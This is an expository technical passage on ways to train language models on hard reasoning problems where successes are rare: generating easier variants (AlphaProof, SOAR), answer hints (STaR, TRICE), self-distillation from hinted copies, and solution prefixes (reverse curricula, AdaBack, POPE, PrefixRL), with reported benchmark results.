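When no suitable easier problems exist, a developer can generate them from the hard one. The largest published example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof combines a neural network that proposes proof steps in Lean with a tree search that tests them.

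AlphaProof's general training used about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from roughly 1 million ordinary mathematics problems. Many translations were inaccurate, but these were still usable as different problems, because the system tried to prove or disprove each statement and Lean could check either result.

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem after a long search, it trains further on variants of that problem. Google's Gemini model writes variants after seeing examples drawn from 791 pairs of problems and variants. It may simplify the original problem, generalise it, propose a lemma or break the proof into smaller steps. A separate program creates more variants by systematically altering the problem's assumptions and conclusions. The most promising variants are then used to generate others, and 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of variants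 per problem.

A copy of the prover then trains on the target and its variants with the same reinforcement learning method as before, stopping once it has proved the target. The table shows the share of problems solved on two benchmarks, with compute measured as the time the work would take on one TPU, a Google AI chip.

| Method | Average compute per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Putnam competition problems |
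|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search, so the table doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplied the search compute by 360 and added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems. If search had kept improving at the same rate, another thousandfold increase would have added about 12 points, while training on variants added 14.6. On the Putnam problems, the same estimate gives about 13.5 points, and the actual gain was 16.7. By this rough measure, variants had a modest advantage, which would be larger if the returns from search had started to shrink.

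At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. One of the three problems was the hardest of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve the other two, both in combinatorics.

### Models that write their own practice problems

AlphaProof depends on Lean to check the answers to its generated problems. In ordinary mathematics, a model that writes a new problem usually has to supply the answer too, and that answer may be wrong.

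Sundaram and colleagues dealt with this by judging problems on their effect on training. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, writes problems with answers without seeing the hard problems. The other, the student, trains on a set of 64 of the teacher's problems for ten steps, then attempts a sample of the hard training problems. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy. The student normally returns to its earlier weights after each trial, but when the average improvement over recent rounds exceeds one percentage point, the improved student becomes the new starting point.

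They then trained a fresh student on the hard problems together with the generated ones that had led to these improvements. Its pass@32 on the held-out hard MATH problems was 9.3 points higher than after training on hard problems alone, roughly double the score. Training on the hard problems with four times as many rollouts added only 2.8 points. The generated problems also improved performance on hard olympiad questions that had not been used to select them.

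When a stronger language model checked these generated problems, it marked only 32.8% as having a fully correct answer. One problem is to find the lowest possible cost of buying more than one tarp for a 15-by-8-metre garden, at 10.50 per square metre. The supplied answer, 1,260, is the price of a single tarp. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear, varied questions mattered more than correct answers. Wrong answers may also do limited harm because an answer that none of the student's rollouts reaches provides no signal. A wrong answer does real damage only when the student makes the same mistake and is rewarded for it.

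Rewarding the teacher for questions of moderate difficulty worked less well. These questions had correct answers more often (55% of the time) but were much less varied. Students of one of the three teachers trained this way made little or no progress on the hard problems.

SOAR takes a lot of compute because it trains several students to judge each set of problems. Training on its problems produced about 75% of the gain from training on the full MATH training set, so developers who already have easier problems would do better to use those. The experiment is more interesting as evidence that a model can write useful practice for problems it can't solve. Even the untrained teacher sometimes wrote useful problems, although less reliably.

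Other methods start from what the model can already do. *OpenSIR* (2025) begins with the problem "What is 1+1?" and has one model write and solve new problems based on earlier ones. It treats the most common answer as correct and uses the level of agreement among the answers to judge whether to trust it. On the pencil problem, this method would accept a wrong answer if most rollouts added the 15 and answered 99.

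*Socratic-Zero* (2025) writes harder versions of problems that the model has mastered. For problems that the model solves only sometimes, it writes new ones that target the mistake in a failed attempt. It doesn't start from problems that are still too difficult. This keeps the new problems near the model's level, but unlike AlphaProof's variants, they aren't aimed at a particular hard problem.

Easier problems can also help without any training. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a simpler related problem, solve it and then attempt the original with that solution in the prompt. On 100 difficult competition problems, this raised a strong open model's accuracy from 69.8% to 72.8%. Taking the most common of three answers, with similar compute, gave 70.0%. Some of the simpler problems helped a lot and others made the model do worse, so the researchers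 also trained models to write better ones.

If a related solution in the prompt raises the model's success rate, it could give training its first correct rollouts. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) uses a similar idea by having the model write three easier problems for each hard one. Their worked solutions serve as context for self-distillation, which trains the model to perform as well without the extra context as with it.

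### Choosing a mixture

GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures in each group of attempts. Groups of eight contain that mix 94% of the time at a success rate of 30%, 98% at 60% and only 8% at 1%. But easy problems can provide a strong signal without teaching the model much about hard ones, as the two-branch graphs did. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the 60% problems did more harm than the 30% ones. Where there is a choice, it seems sensible to start with the hardest problems that still produce regular successes.

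A few easy problems may be enough. Sundaram and colleagues found that random samples of 128 MATH problems worked about as well as the full set. In contrast, adding 1,000 easy problems to 256 hard ones lowered single-attempt accuracy on the hard set to 2.24%. If the model makes steady progress on the hard problems alone, easier ones may be unnecessary, unless the aim is better performance on new problems of moderate difficulty.

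There is no settled rule for when to move from easier problems to hard ones. Sundaram and colleagues trained on generated problems for 64 steps before switching to the hard MATH problems, but mixed the two throughout for their other datasets. They chose whichever schedule worked better with their comparison methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trains on a broad set first, then compares three options for the second stage: a mixture, hard problems alone, and hard problems with partial solutions.

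AlphaProof continuously adjusts which problems it selects. It prioritizes problems it has rarely tried and those with mixed recent results over those it keeps solving or keeps failing. When it returns to a problem it has been failing, it allows a longer search, up to a limit. This avoids both a fixed schedule and the permanent removal of problems that might become solvable later.

Whatever mixture they use, developers should measure success on the hard problems separately. The average reward on the two-branch mixture rose to 0.5 while the model solved none of the hard graphs, and in Qu and colleagues' experiment, AIME scores rose as success on the hard set fell. Developers can also run a short trial, training a copy of the model on only the candidate easy problems and then giving it fresh attempts at the hard ones. On the star graphs, this trial would have identified the 5-by-5 set before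 any training on the hard graphs.

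## Giving the model the answer as a hint

A math verifier checks rollouts against the correct answer, so most training sets already contain it. When the model fails a problem, a developer can put that answer in the prompt and ask for the reasoning. Explaining why the answer to the pencil problem is 69 may be easier than finding it. The developer then trains the model on the explanation, with the answer removed from the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this *rationalization*, and it takes far less work than writing new problems or solutions.

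### The STaR loop

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, adds rationalization to the filter-and-finetune loop. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples and attempts each training problem.
2. The filter keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. The model retries each failed problem with the correct answer in the prompt. In a multiple-choice question, the hint marks the right option.
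4. The filter keeps the retries that end in the correct answer and deletes the hint from their prompts, as if the model had reasoned unaided.
5. Fine-tuning starts again from the original pretrained model, using both sets of solutions, and the new model begins the next round.

The hints are meant to keep the hardest problems in the training set, so the loop doesn't stall when the model stops solving new ones.

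Hints made the biggest difference in addition, where the model writes out each column and its carry. Before training, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%. Hints also let the model learn several lengths at once, whereas without them it was generally poor at sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give answers without working.

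The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems like the pencil problem.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Test accuracy with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training problems solved unaided, in the run without hints | 69.7% | 25.0% |
| Training problems solved unaided, in the run with hints | 78.2% | 28.2% |
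| Further training problems solved only with the hint | 8.5% | 0.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, the hint led the model to the correct answer on about 39% of the problems it still failed without it. On GSM8K the figure was 0.7%, or roughly 37 problems, so the hints added very little reasoning to train on. The run with hints answered about eight more of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly, but it also had ten more rounds of training.

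A hint can't replace basic ability either. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop started even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues also tried raising the sampling temperature instead of giving hints, but this produced worse models than the plain loop. More of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and on addition problems the written working drifted into nonsense. Higher temperatures may be a problem mainly for weak models. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, sampled at a higher temperature from PaLM 2-M, a stronger Google model. They also saw right answers with wrong reasoning, but the model still improved on most tasks.

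### What the hint does to the probabilities

Let x be the problem, r the reasoning and y the correct answer. Without a hint, the model draws its reasoning from p(r|x). The success probability adds up all the reasoning that leads to y:

s = Σ p(r|x) · p(y|x,r)

Once the reasoning is complete it normally settles the answer, so p(y|x,r) is 1 or 0. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of reasoning given that the answer is correct:

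p(r|x,y) = p(r|x) · p(y|x,r) / s

Ideal filtering samples from p(r|x,y), but each sample takes 1/s rollouts on average. Zelikman and colleagues describe the hint as a way to sample from p(r|x,y) without the repeated rollouts. But a model with the answer in its prompt does not apply Bayes' rule, so it samples from a different distribution, q(r|x,y), which depends on how the model reacts to being told the answer.

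Phan and colleagues relate STaR to *expectation-maximisation*, a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, in this case the reasoning. The expectation step samples reasoning from p(r|x,y), and the maximisation step makes that reasoning more likely given x alone. Repeating the two steps raises log s. As an earlier section explained, the slope of log s is an average over correct solutions alone. STaR samples some of its reasoning from q instead of p(r|x,y), which is one reason Phan and colleagues call it a biased version of expectation-maximisation.

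*Importance weights* can correct for the substitution. Each correct hinted solution counts in proportion to

w = p(r|x) / q(r|x,y)

If q gives some probability to every correct solution, the expected value of the weight w over hinted samples, counting wrong ones as zero, equals s. STaR leaves out these weights, so it counts every correct hinted solution equally.

In the pencil problem, suppose a weak model has two ways of reaching 69. It can multiply 7 by 12 and subtract 15, or it can write "Maya has 69 pencils left, so the answer is 69", which it would hardly ever write without the hint.

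| | Derives 69 | Assumes 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the hint | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Probability with the hint | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight w | 0.01 | 0.0000011 |
| Share of training without weights | 10% | 90% |
| Share of training with weights | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The hint raises the rate of derivations from one in 1,000 attempts to one in ten. But without the weights, nine out of ten training examples assume the answer, and fine-tuning on them teaches the model to write 69 after this particular problem. If Maya instead buys 9 boxes and gives away 20 pencils, the model knows how to word the answer but not how to calculate that it is 88. The original problem would no longer count as a zero-success problem, even though the model had learned nothing it could use on other problems.

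The weights favour whatever reasoning the model was most likely to write unaided, even if it is invalid, so they can favour a solution whose mistakes cancel out. They also work badly on long texts, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Most of these ratios are below 1, so longer reasoning tends to get a smaller weight. When Phan and colleagues tried a method with such weights, the reasoning sometimes shrank to nothing.

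Careful tuning could prevent that, but the hinted sampler then learned to reason as if it had no hint, ignore the result and give the correct answer at the end. In one run, the hint mainly affected the final answer, where the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted distributions was 42.5, compared with 0.61 over the entire reasoning.

Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, uses the hint only to generate a first solution to each problem. Whenever the model later solves the problem unaided, the new solution replaces the old one. TRICE averaged 72.8% over 27 reasoning tasks, and STaR averaged 62.0%. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%, but filtering without hints scored 77.9%, so hints were not essential there. STaR also trained for many steps on each fixed set of solutions and nearly memorised them, which is probably part of why it scored lower.

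Another option is to improve the hinted sampler. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a sampler to match p(r|x,y), then fine-tunes the model on the sampler's reasoning. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to work both with and without the hint. The unhinted version learns from the hinted version's attempts, with the ratio w included. The hinted version is rewarded for success and penalized for text that is unlikely under the unhinted version. In the pencil example, the penalty would be about three times as large for the response that assumes 69 as for the one that derives it.

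### Answers that are easier to justify than to find

Some answers are hard to discover but easy to check. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest prime factor of 8,051. A model given the answer, 83, can divide 8,051 by it to get 97, and a verifier will accept the result. With the hint removed, this solution begins by guessing 83 for no reason. A more useful solution would use the fact that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but knowing that the answer is 83 does little to help the model find that step.

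Addition is different because the working is the same whether or not the model is given the total. The total only helps it avoid or catch mistakes. Good working written with the hint is therefore what the model needs to write without it, which may be why hints helped so much on that task.

On CommonsenseQA, the model wrote both useful and empty explanations. When asked where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel has run home, it wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." The reasoning is true but doesn't support the answer. In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in some of the training prompts so that the model wouldn't forget how to use them. The model learned that the hinted option was always right. When asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport and then chose the train station.

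*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the answer from the method more cleanly, using arithmetic problems that must be worked in base 9. It trains a model to match a copy of itself that has extra information. When the copy had a full worked response, the share of the trained model's calculations written in base 9 was 7% with a fixed copy and 89% with one that was gradually updated during training. When the copy had only the final base-9 number, the share stayed below 4% in every setting, so the answer alone did not lead the model to the method.

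Before training on hinted solutions, a developer could adapt the test described earlier, in which Qian and colleagues had models write new endings to their solutions. The developer should remove the hint and cut each solution just before the answer first appears. If a solution starts by assuming the answer, cutting there leaves nothing useful.

### Hints that leave the answer out

Later methods bring hints into reinforcement learning. Like STaR, *ExPO* (2025) has the model write explanations after seeing the answer, and it uses them as positive examples for hard problems. It reports that these explanations often contain more correct steps than the model's ordinary attempts and still resemble its usual writing. Other methods give the solver only an idea, not the answer.

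In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) have the model write its own hints. Before training, the model reads a problem and its answer, explains the answer, and condenses the explanation into a general cue about the knowledge required. For the pencil problem, the cue might be to find the total before taking anything away. During GRPO, the hint appears only if every rollout in a group fails. The model then writes a new group of rollouts, with the hint in all but one of the prompts. Chen, Peng and colleagues assume that what the model learns with hints will carry over to problems without them.

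They compared four kinds of hint, and the more a hint gave away, the worse the trained model performed:

- **General cues** worked best.
- **The first quarter of a solution** worked slightly less well.
- **A full explanation of the answer** was less effective, partly because such explanations often reveal the answer.
- **The answer itself** did the most harm, because the model often learned to copy it without reasoning.

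On the Llama model tested, introducing hints after ordinary GRPO had levelled off gave 58.0% accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 56.1% when hints were available from the start. Giving late hints on every problem, including those the model could solve, reduced accuracy to 53.1%.

Self-written hints raised the average score across six benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points over GRPO in three models. Chen and colleagues also found that the share of training problems with at least one success per group rose from 66% to 70% with hints but stayed near 66% under GRPO, so some problems that had given no signal began to provide one.

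The evidence that hints made new test problems solvable is weaker. With 1,024 attempts per question, the Llama model solved 67.2% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, before training. It solved under 64% after GRPO and 69.7% after training with hints. But GPQA questions have four options, so 1,024 random guesses per question would almost certainly solve all of them. A score of 67.2% means the model never chose the right option on about a third of the questions, and more varied guessing alone could raise the score. On the MATH problems, where guessing is much harder, hints did not raise the share solved in 1,024 attempts, but the base model had already solved 96.4%, which left little room for improvement.

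A model that sees the answer while writing a hint may reveal it. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) trains models to propose research ideas and generates its training data with a reference idea in the prompt. Without safeguards, all outputs leaked the hidden material. With specially written prompts, five of six strategies reduced real leakage to 0–2%. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs its hint-writer never to reveal the answer and asks for hints at three levels of detail. *RLAD* (2025) rewards general advice according to how well it helps a solver, and uses a second language model to check whether the advice contains the answer.

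A hint that omits the answer can still be too helpful if the model comes to depend on it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a hint-writer alongside the solver and scores each hint on whether it produces successes in a group of attempts that had none, and whether the benefit is likely to transfer to the problem without the hint. Hints that reveal the answer or a key calculation get a fixed penalty. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Baidu, describes adding partial sketches of the reasoning to hard problems and showing less of each sketch as training progresses.

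### Matching a hinted copy of the model

Even with hints, reinforcement learning needs at least one correct rollout. *On-policy self-distillation* does not. In this method, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the model being trained is the student, and a frozen copy of it with a worked solution in its prompt is the teacher. The student writes a response without the hint. The teacher writes nothing. At each token of the student's response, it only gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then reduces

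average over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

On the pencil problem, suppose the student has written "84" and is about to add 15, assigning 90% probability to the plus sign and 10% to the minus sign. The teacher, which is given the solution, assigns 95% to the minus sign. Training makes the student more likely to subtract at that point, whether or not the finished response is correct. The policy can therefore change even when every rollout in a group fails.

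Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 and averaged their accuracy over three competition benchmarks. The GRPO column gives the best result from 500 steps of training.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, best result | Self-distillation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% |
| 4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| 8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% |

Self-distillation clearly outperformed GRPO only for the smallest model, but it used far less text. It generated one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each for GRPO.

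The hint can also teach the student to express too little doubt. A teacher that has the solution has little need to reconsider its work, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to avoid these words too, although it still needs to reconsider its work when it has no solution to consult. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, Kaur and colleagues found that the accuracy of models trained to think at length before answering fell by up to 17% in relative terms.

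The review also covers a comparison by Yu and colleagues, who distilled a stronger model into a weaker one. The student scored 63.0% on a Chinese exam benchmark when the teacher was given no hint, 59.5% when it was given only the final answer, and 71.3% when it was given step-by-step hints with the calculations left undone. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) applies the same idea to self-distillation, replacing the full solution with an outline of how to solve the problem.

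### How much of the gain comes from the hint

In Zhao and colleagues' best results, the teacher had another advantage besides seeing the solution. Qwen3 models can answer directly or first write a long passage of thinking, and the teacher used the thinking mode while the student answered directly. The student might therefore have improved by learning from the thinking mode, even if the teacher had not seen the solution.

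Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* by keeping the two modes fixed and changing only the hint. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, then tested it with thinking enabled on new problems from the same collection.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain over the base model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
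| Nothing | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| A complete reasoning trace | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain came without any hint, and a wrong answer worked about as well as no hint. The polished solution beat no hint by 1.30 points, but that difference could be due to chance after accounting for the number of hints tested. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, a full reasoning trace added two points midway through training, but by the end every version compared had fallen below the base model.

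Gains were largest on problems that the Qwen model had failed in all four direct attempts. With thinking on, the same untrained model got 62% of its attempts at these problems right, so many of the failures came from answering directly. The gains may therefore not show progress on true zero-success problems.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) collected harder problems, those in MATH that Qwen3 models had failed in all 12 attempts. They gave each model four new attempts under three conditions.

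| Model | Number of problems | Problem only | With another problem's solution | With the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 111 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| 4B | 44 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| 8B | 35 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

The correct solution clearly helped, but judges who read the responses behind the confirmed improvements found that 33.3% closely copied the supplied solution and only 45.7% were self-contained. A filter that checks only final answers would have kept all of these responses. Even with the solution in view, the models identified only 13% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error.

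The student learned much less. Qiu and Agarwal trained models on small sets of problems that they had failed in all 16 direct attempts. After about 16 passes through each set, the models got only 3.2% to 7.2% of direct attempts at those problems right. With thinking on, the same trained models got 62% to 78% right. Because the sets were so small, training involved at most about 30 updates, and longer training might have achieved more. At the direct success rates, 23% to 45% of groups of eight attempts would still contain at least one correct answer, which gives ordinary GRPO something to reinforce.

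They also compared teachers that saw the solution with teachers that saw only the problem, using five competition benchmarks. When the students answered directly, those taught without the solution scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher at the three model sizes, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the teacher's thinking mode, and giving the teacher the solution often reduced that benefit.

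The solution did help in one experiment where a difference in thinking mode could not explain the gain. Qiu and Agarwal put both teacher and student in thinking mode, so without the solution the two would have started out identical and training would have changed nothing. Standard self-distillation left the models 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they began. A modified version, Purified OPSD, discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps its targets close to the base model's own predictions. It left the models 0.7 to 1.9 points above where they began.

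## Giving the model part of a solution

Some training sets contain worked solutions as well as answers. With *prefix guidance*, a developer shows the model the opening of a solution (the *prefix*), lets it write the rest, and has the verifier mark the final answer as usual. On the pencil problem, the prefix could be "7 × 12 = 84", which leaves only the subtraction. In the factoring example, it could supply the useful first step, which the answer alone did not reveal.

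### Working backwards from the end

In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, the model gets each step right half the time, so it needs about a million attempts per success if it starts from the beginning. When the prefix contains the first 19 steps, the model has to write only the last one, which takes two attempts on average. If one success is enough to master that step, the developer can then shorten the prefix to 18 steps, and the model again needs about two attempts, because it already knows how to write step 20. Continuing until the prefix is empty takes 20 stages and about 40 attempts. The model writes about 420 steps in total, compared with about 20 million without prefixes.

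This assumes that someone has a correct solution, that it divides into steps, and that the model masters each step after one success and never forgets it. The last assumption is the least realistic, but the method doesn't need it to hold exactly. If the model gets each practised step right only 90% of the time, the final stage takes about 15 attempts and the whole process about 130. If practice doesn't improve the model's success rate on the steps at all, the final stage again takes a million attempts.

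Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used this method on an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game that scored 71,500. Their agent began practicing near the end of the recording, and they moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from there. The finished agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500, partly by collecting diamonds that the recorded player had missed. But its average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

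*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier robotics paper, trained simulated robots without a recording on tasks such as putting a key in a keyhole. Its method found new starting positions by making random movements from positions near the goal. It kept the positions from which the robot's expected reward was neither too low nor too high, according to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020). Text has no obvious equivalent, since random changes to a finished proof rarely leave a valid half-finished one, so language-model versions cut up known solutions instead.

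### Reverse curricula and adaptive prefixes

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, cut each solution at five or six points and first trained Llama2-7B in stages to complete it from shorter and shorter prefixes, ending with none. Performance dropped sharply at each change of stage, perhaps because the model had overfitted to the short endings it practised first. Over eight reasoning tasks, this staged training averaged 62.8%, only slightly above the 61.5% of ordinary reinforcement learning. Mixing all the starting points from the outset raised the average to 65.6%. Removing the harder starting points, those furthest from the answer, hurt performance more than removing the longest prefixes, which did little harm.

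A mixture uses the same cuts throughout training, regardless of how well the model is doing on a given problem. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the prefix for each problem separately. Its method, AdaBack, works like a binary search. If it reveals half of a solution and the model's average reward falls below a chosen threshold, it reveals a random share between half and the whole on the next pass. If the reward reaches the threshold, the next share is between zero and half. The prefix shrinks as the model improves, and occasionally the method reveals nothing, so that the model also trains on solving the problem without help.

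Amani and colleagues built an artificial task to show when a model needs part of the solution. The model receives 16 bits and writes a pair of bits for each one. It can choose the first bit of the pair freely. The second must be 1 if an odd number of ones appear among the input bit, the bit it chose and the second bit of the previous pair, and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses gets each second bit right half the time, and the whole answer right on average once in 65,536 attempts.

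They first fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on 1,024 solved examples, which taught it the format but not the rule. Reinforcement learning then made no further progress, and the average reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for correct formatting. AdaBack solved the task in under 700 training steps, while the mixture of starting points used by Xi and colleagues took more than 16,000 steps to reach a reward of 0.8.

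Differences were smaller on natural-language problems. The table shows test accuracy for a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The second and third columns cover variants of the GSM8K word problems, one with every number written in base 7 and the other with pairs of problems combined. DeepScaleR is a harder set of math problems.

| Training | GSM8K | Base 7 | Two problems joined | DeepScaleR |
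|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 63.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions, then reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 45.4% | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| AdaBack | 73.3% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions, then AdaBack | 70.7% | 49.9% | 42.2% | 12.5% |

Plain reinforcement learning did badly on the two variants, but it was also the only method that never saw the solutions. Fine-tuning on the solutions before reinforcement learning made up most of the difference. AdaBack on its own scored at most 6.5 points higher than this combination, and it scored 1.5 points lower on the base-7 problems.

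AdaBack had no clear advantage over the simple mixture on GSM8K, where solutions are short and break cleanly into lines. It did not help models that already solved nearly all the training problems after a few hundred steps, such as an instruction-tuned Llama on MATH. It also has trouble with very large datasets. If training visits each problem only once or twice, AdaBack has no history for setting that problem's prefix and must use averages over other problems.

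Later methods choose the prefix length in other ways. *Agent-G^2* (2026) draws it at random from a distribution estimated for each cluster of tasks, which avoids extra test rollouts. It applies prefixes to long tasks for AI agents, and notes that earlier methods were evaluated almost entirely on mathematics. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), which trains recommendation systems, finds the shortest useful prefix before training and keeps it fixed. This gave a steadier signal than adjusting the prefix during training, and used fewer rollouts.

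### POPE

POPE, the method that Qu and colleagues propose for their hard set, also fixes the prefix in advance. It has four steps:

1. Cut a human-written solution at evenly spaced points and let the base model try to finish from each. Keep the shortest prefix that leads to at least one success. If none does, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. Put the problem and the prefix in the prompt, and instruct the model to study the partial solution, work out what it has already established, and continue from there.
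3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided problems (with the prefix) and unguided ones (without it).
4. Reinforce only what the model writes. The prefix is part of the prompt, so training never treats it as text to imitate.

POPE keeps the prefix the same length throughout rather than gradually shortening it, so the model has to go directly from the guided version to the unguided one.

Qu and colleagues compared training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these 256 problems with and without prefixes. HMMT is a competition run by Harvard and MIT students and is usually harder than AIME. None of these tests included prefixes.

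| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| 256 hard, with POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 37.81% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 37.03% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy, with POPE | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 40.45% |

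When the training set contained only hard problems, POPE raised pass@16 on them by almost 10 percentage points, or about 25 problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose by only two points, so the main benefit was solving a wider range of problems. The prefixes made a much bigger difference when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. With POPE, the model kept most of its progress on the hard problems and still benefited on AIME from training on the easy ones.

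The hard-set figures come from the training problems, some of which the base model could already solve occasionally. The comparison is therefore good evidence that prefixes speed up and broaden learning where successes are rare, but weaker evidence about their effect on problems the model would never have solved.

### Why the skill carries over

Training a model to finish a problem from halfway can help it solve the problem from the beginning, although these are different tasks and the transfer isn't guaranteed. Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by dividing the problem in two. The model must first reach a promising intermediate point and then finish from there. If it succeeds at each half 1% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.01%. If guided practice raises its success rate on the second half to 50%, the overall rate rises to 0.5%, even though the model is no better at the first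 half. The chance that a group of eight unguided attempts contains at least one success then rises from 0.08% to 3.9%, and ordinary training can build on those successes.

Learning to continue from a partial solution helps a model solve the whole problem only if it can reach, unaided, a point it has learned to continue from. The model may essentially never produce a long human-written prefix on its own. But reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, checking them or trying them another way. When a response that starts from the prefix does this, it covers ideas close to the start of the problem, some of which the model might also reach without guidance. Training on the successful responses then teaches the model how to continue from those points too.

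To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction so that it told the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to it. Performance on guided problems improved, but pass@32 on the unguided ones fell. They also compared responses to one of the problems and found that the model trained with the original instruction used several ideas from the prefix when it later worked without the prefix, while the model trained with the new instruction used a different approach.

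The result supports the explanation, but it also shows that the prefix can get into the training data, because training reinforces any restatement of the prefix in a successful response. POPE never trains the model to imitate the human text directly, but it can still teach the model to write the opening of the solution in its own words. That may be a large part of why it works. The new instruction also made guided responses begin in the middle of the argument, so they looked less like responses to the original problem. This could be a simpler reason for the weaker transfer.

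*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) tries to close the gap between the two versions more directly. It generates responses with the prefix, then calculates the update as if the model had seen only the original problem. It corrects for the difference in prompts with importance weights like those in the previous section.

### Reusing the model's own successes

POPE needs someone to have written a solution. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, take solutions from the model itself. Their method, PrefixRL, samples responses to each hard problem until the model solves it once. It then cuts the successful response at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trains the model on the original problem and on the problem followed by each of the three prefixes.

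The update leaves out the prefix tokens, which is called *masking* the gradient. Without masking, each success would raise the probability of a long run of tokens that the model almost never writes, and each failure would lower the probability of a correct prefix.

The initial sampling takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, ordinary training with groups of eight would produce a success about once in 250 groups, use it for an update and discard it. PrefixRL can start from the same success hundreds of times.

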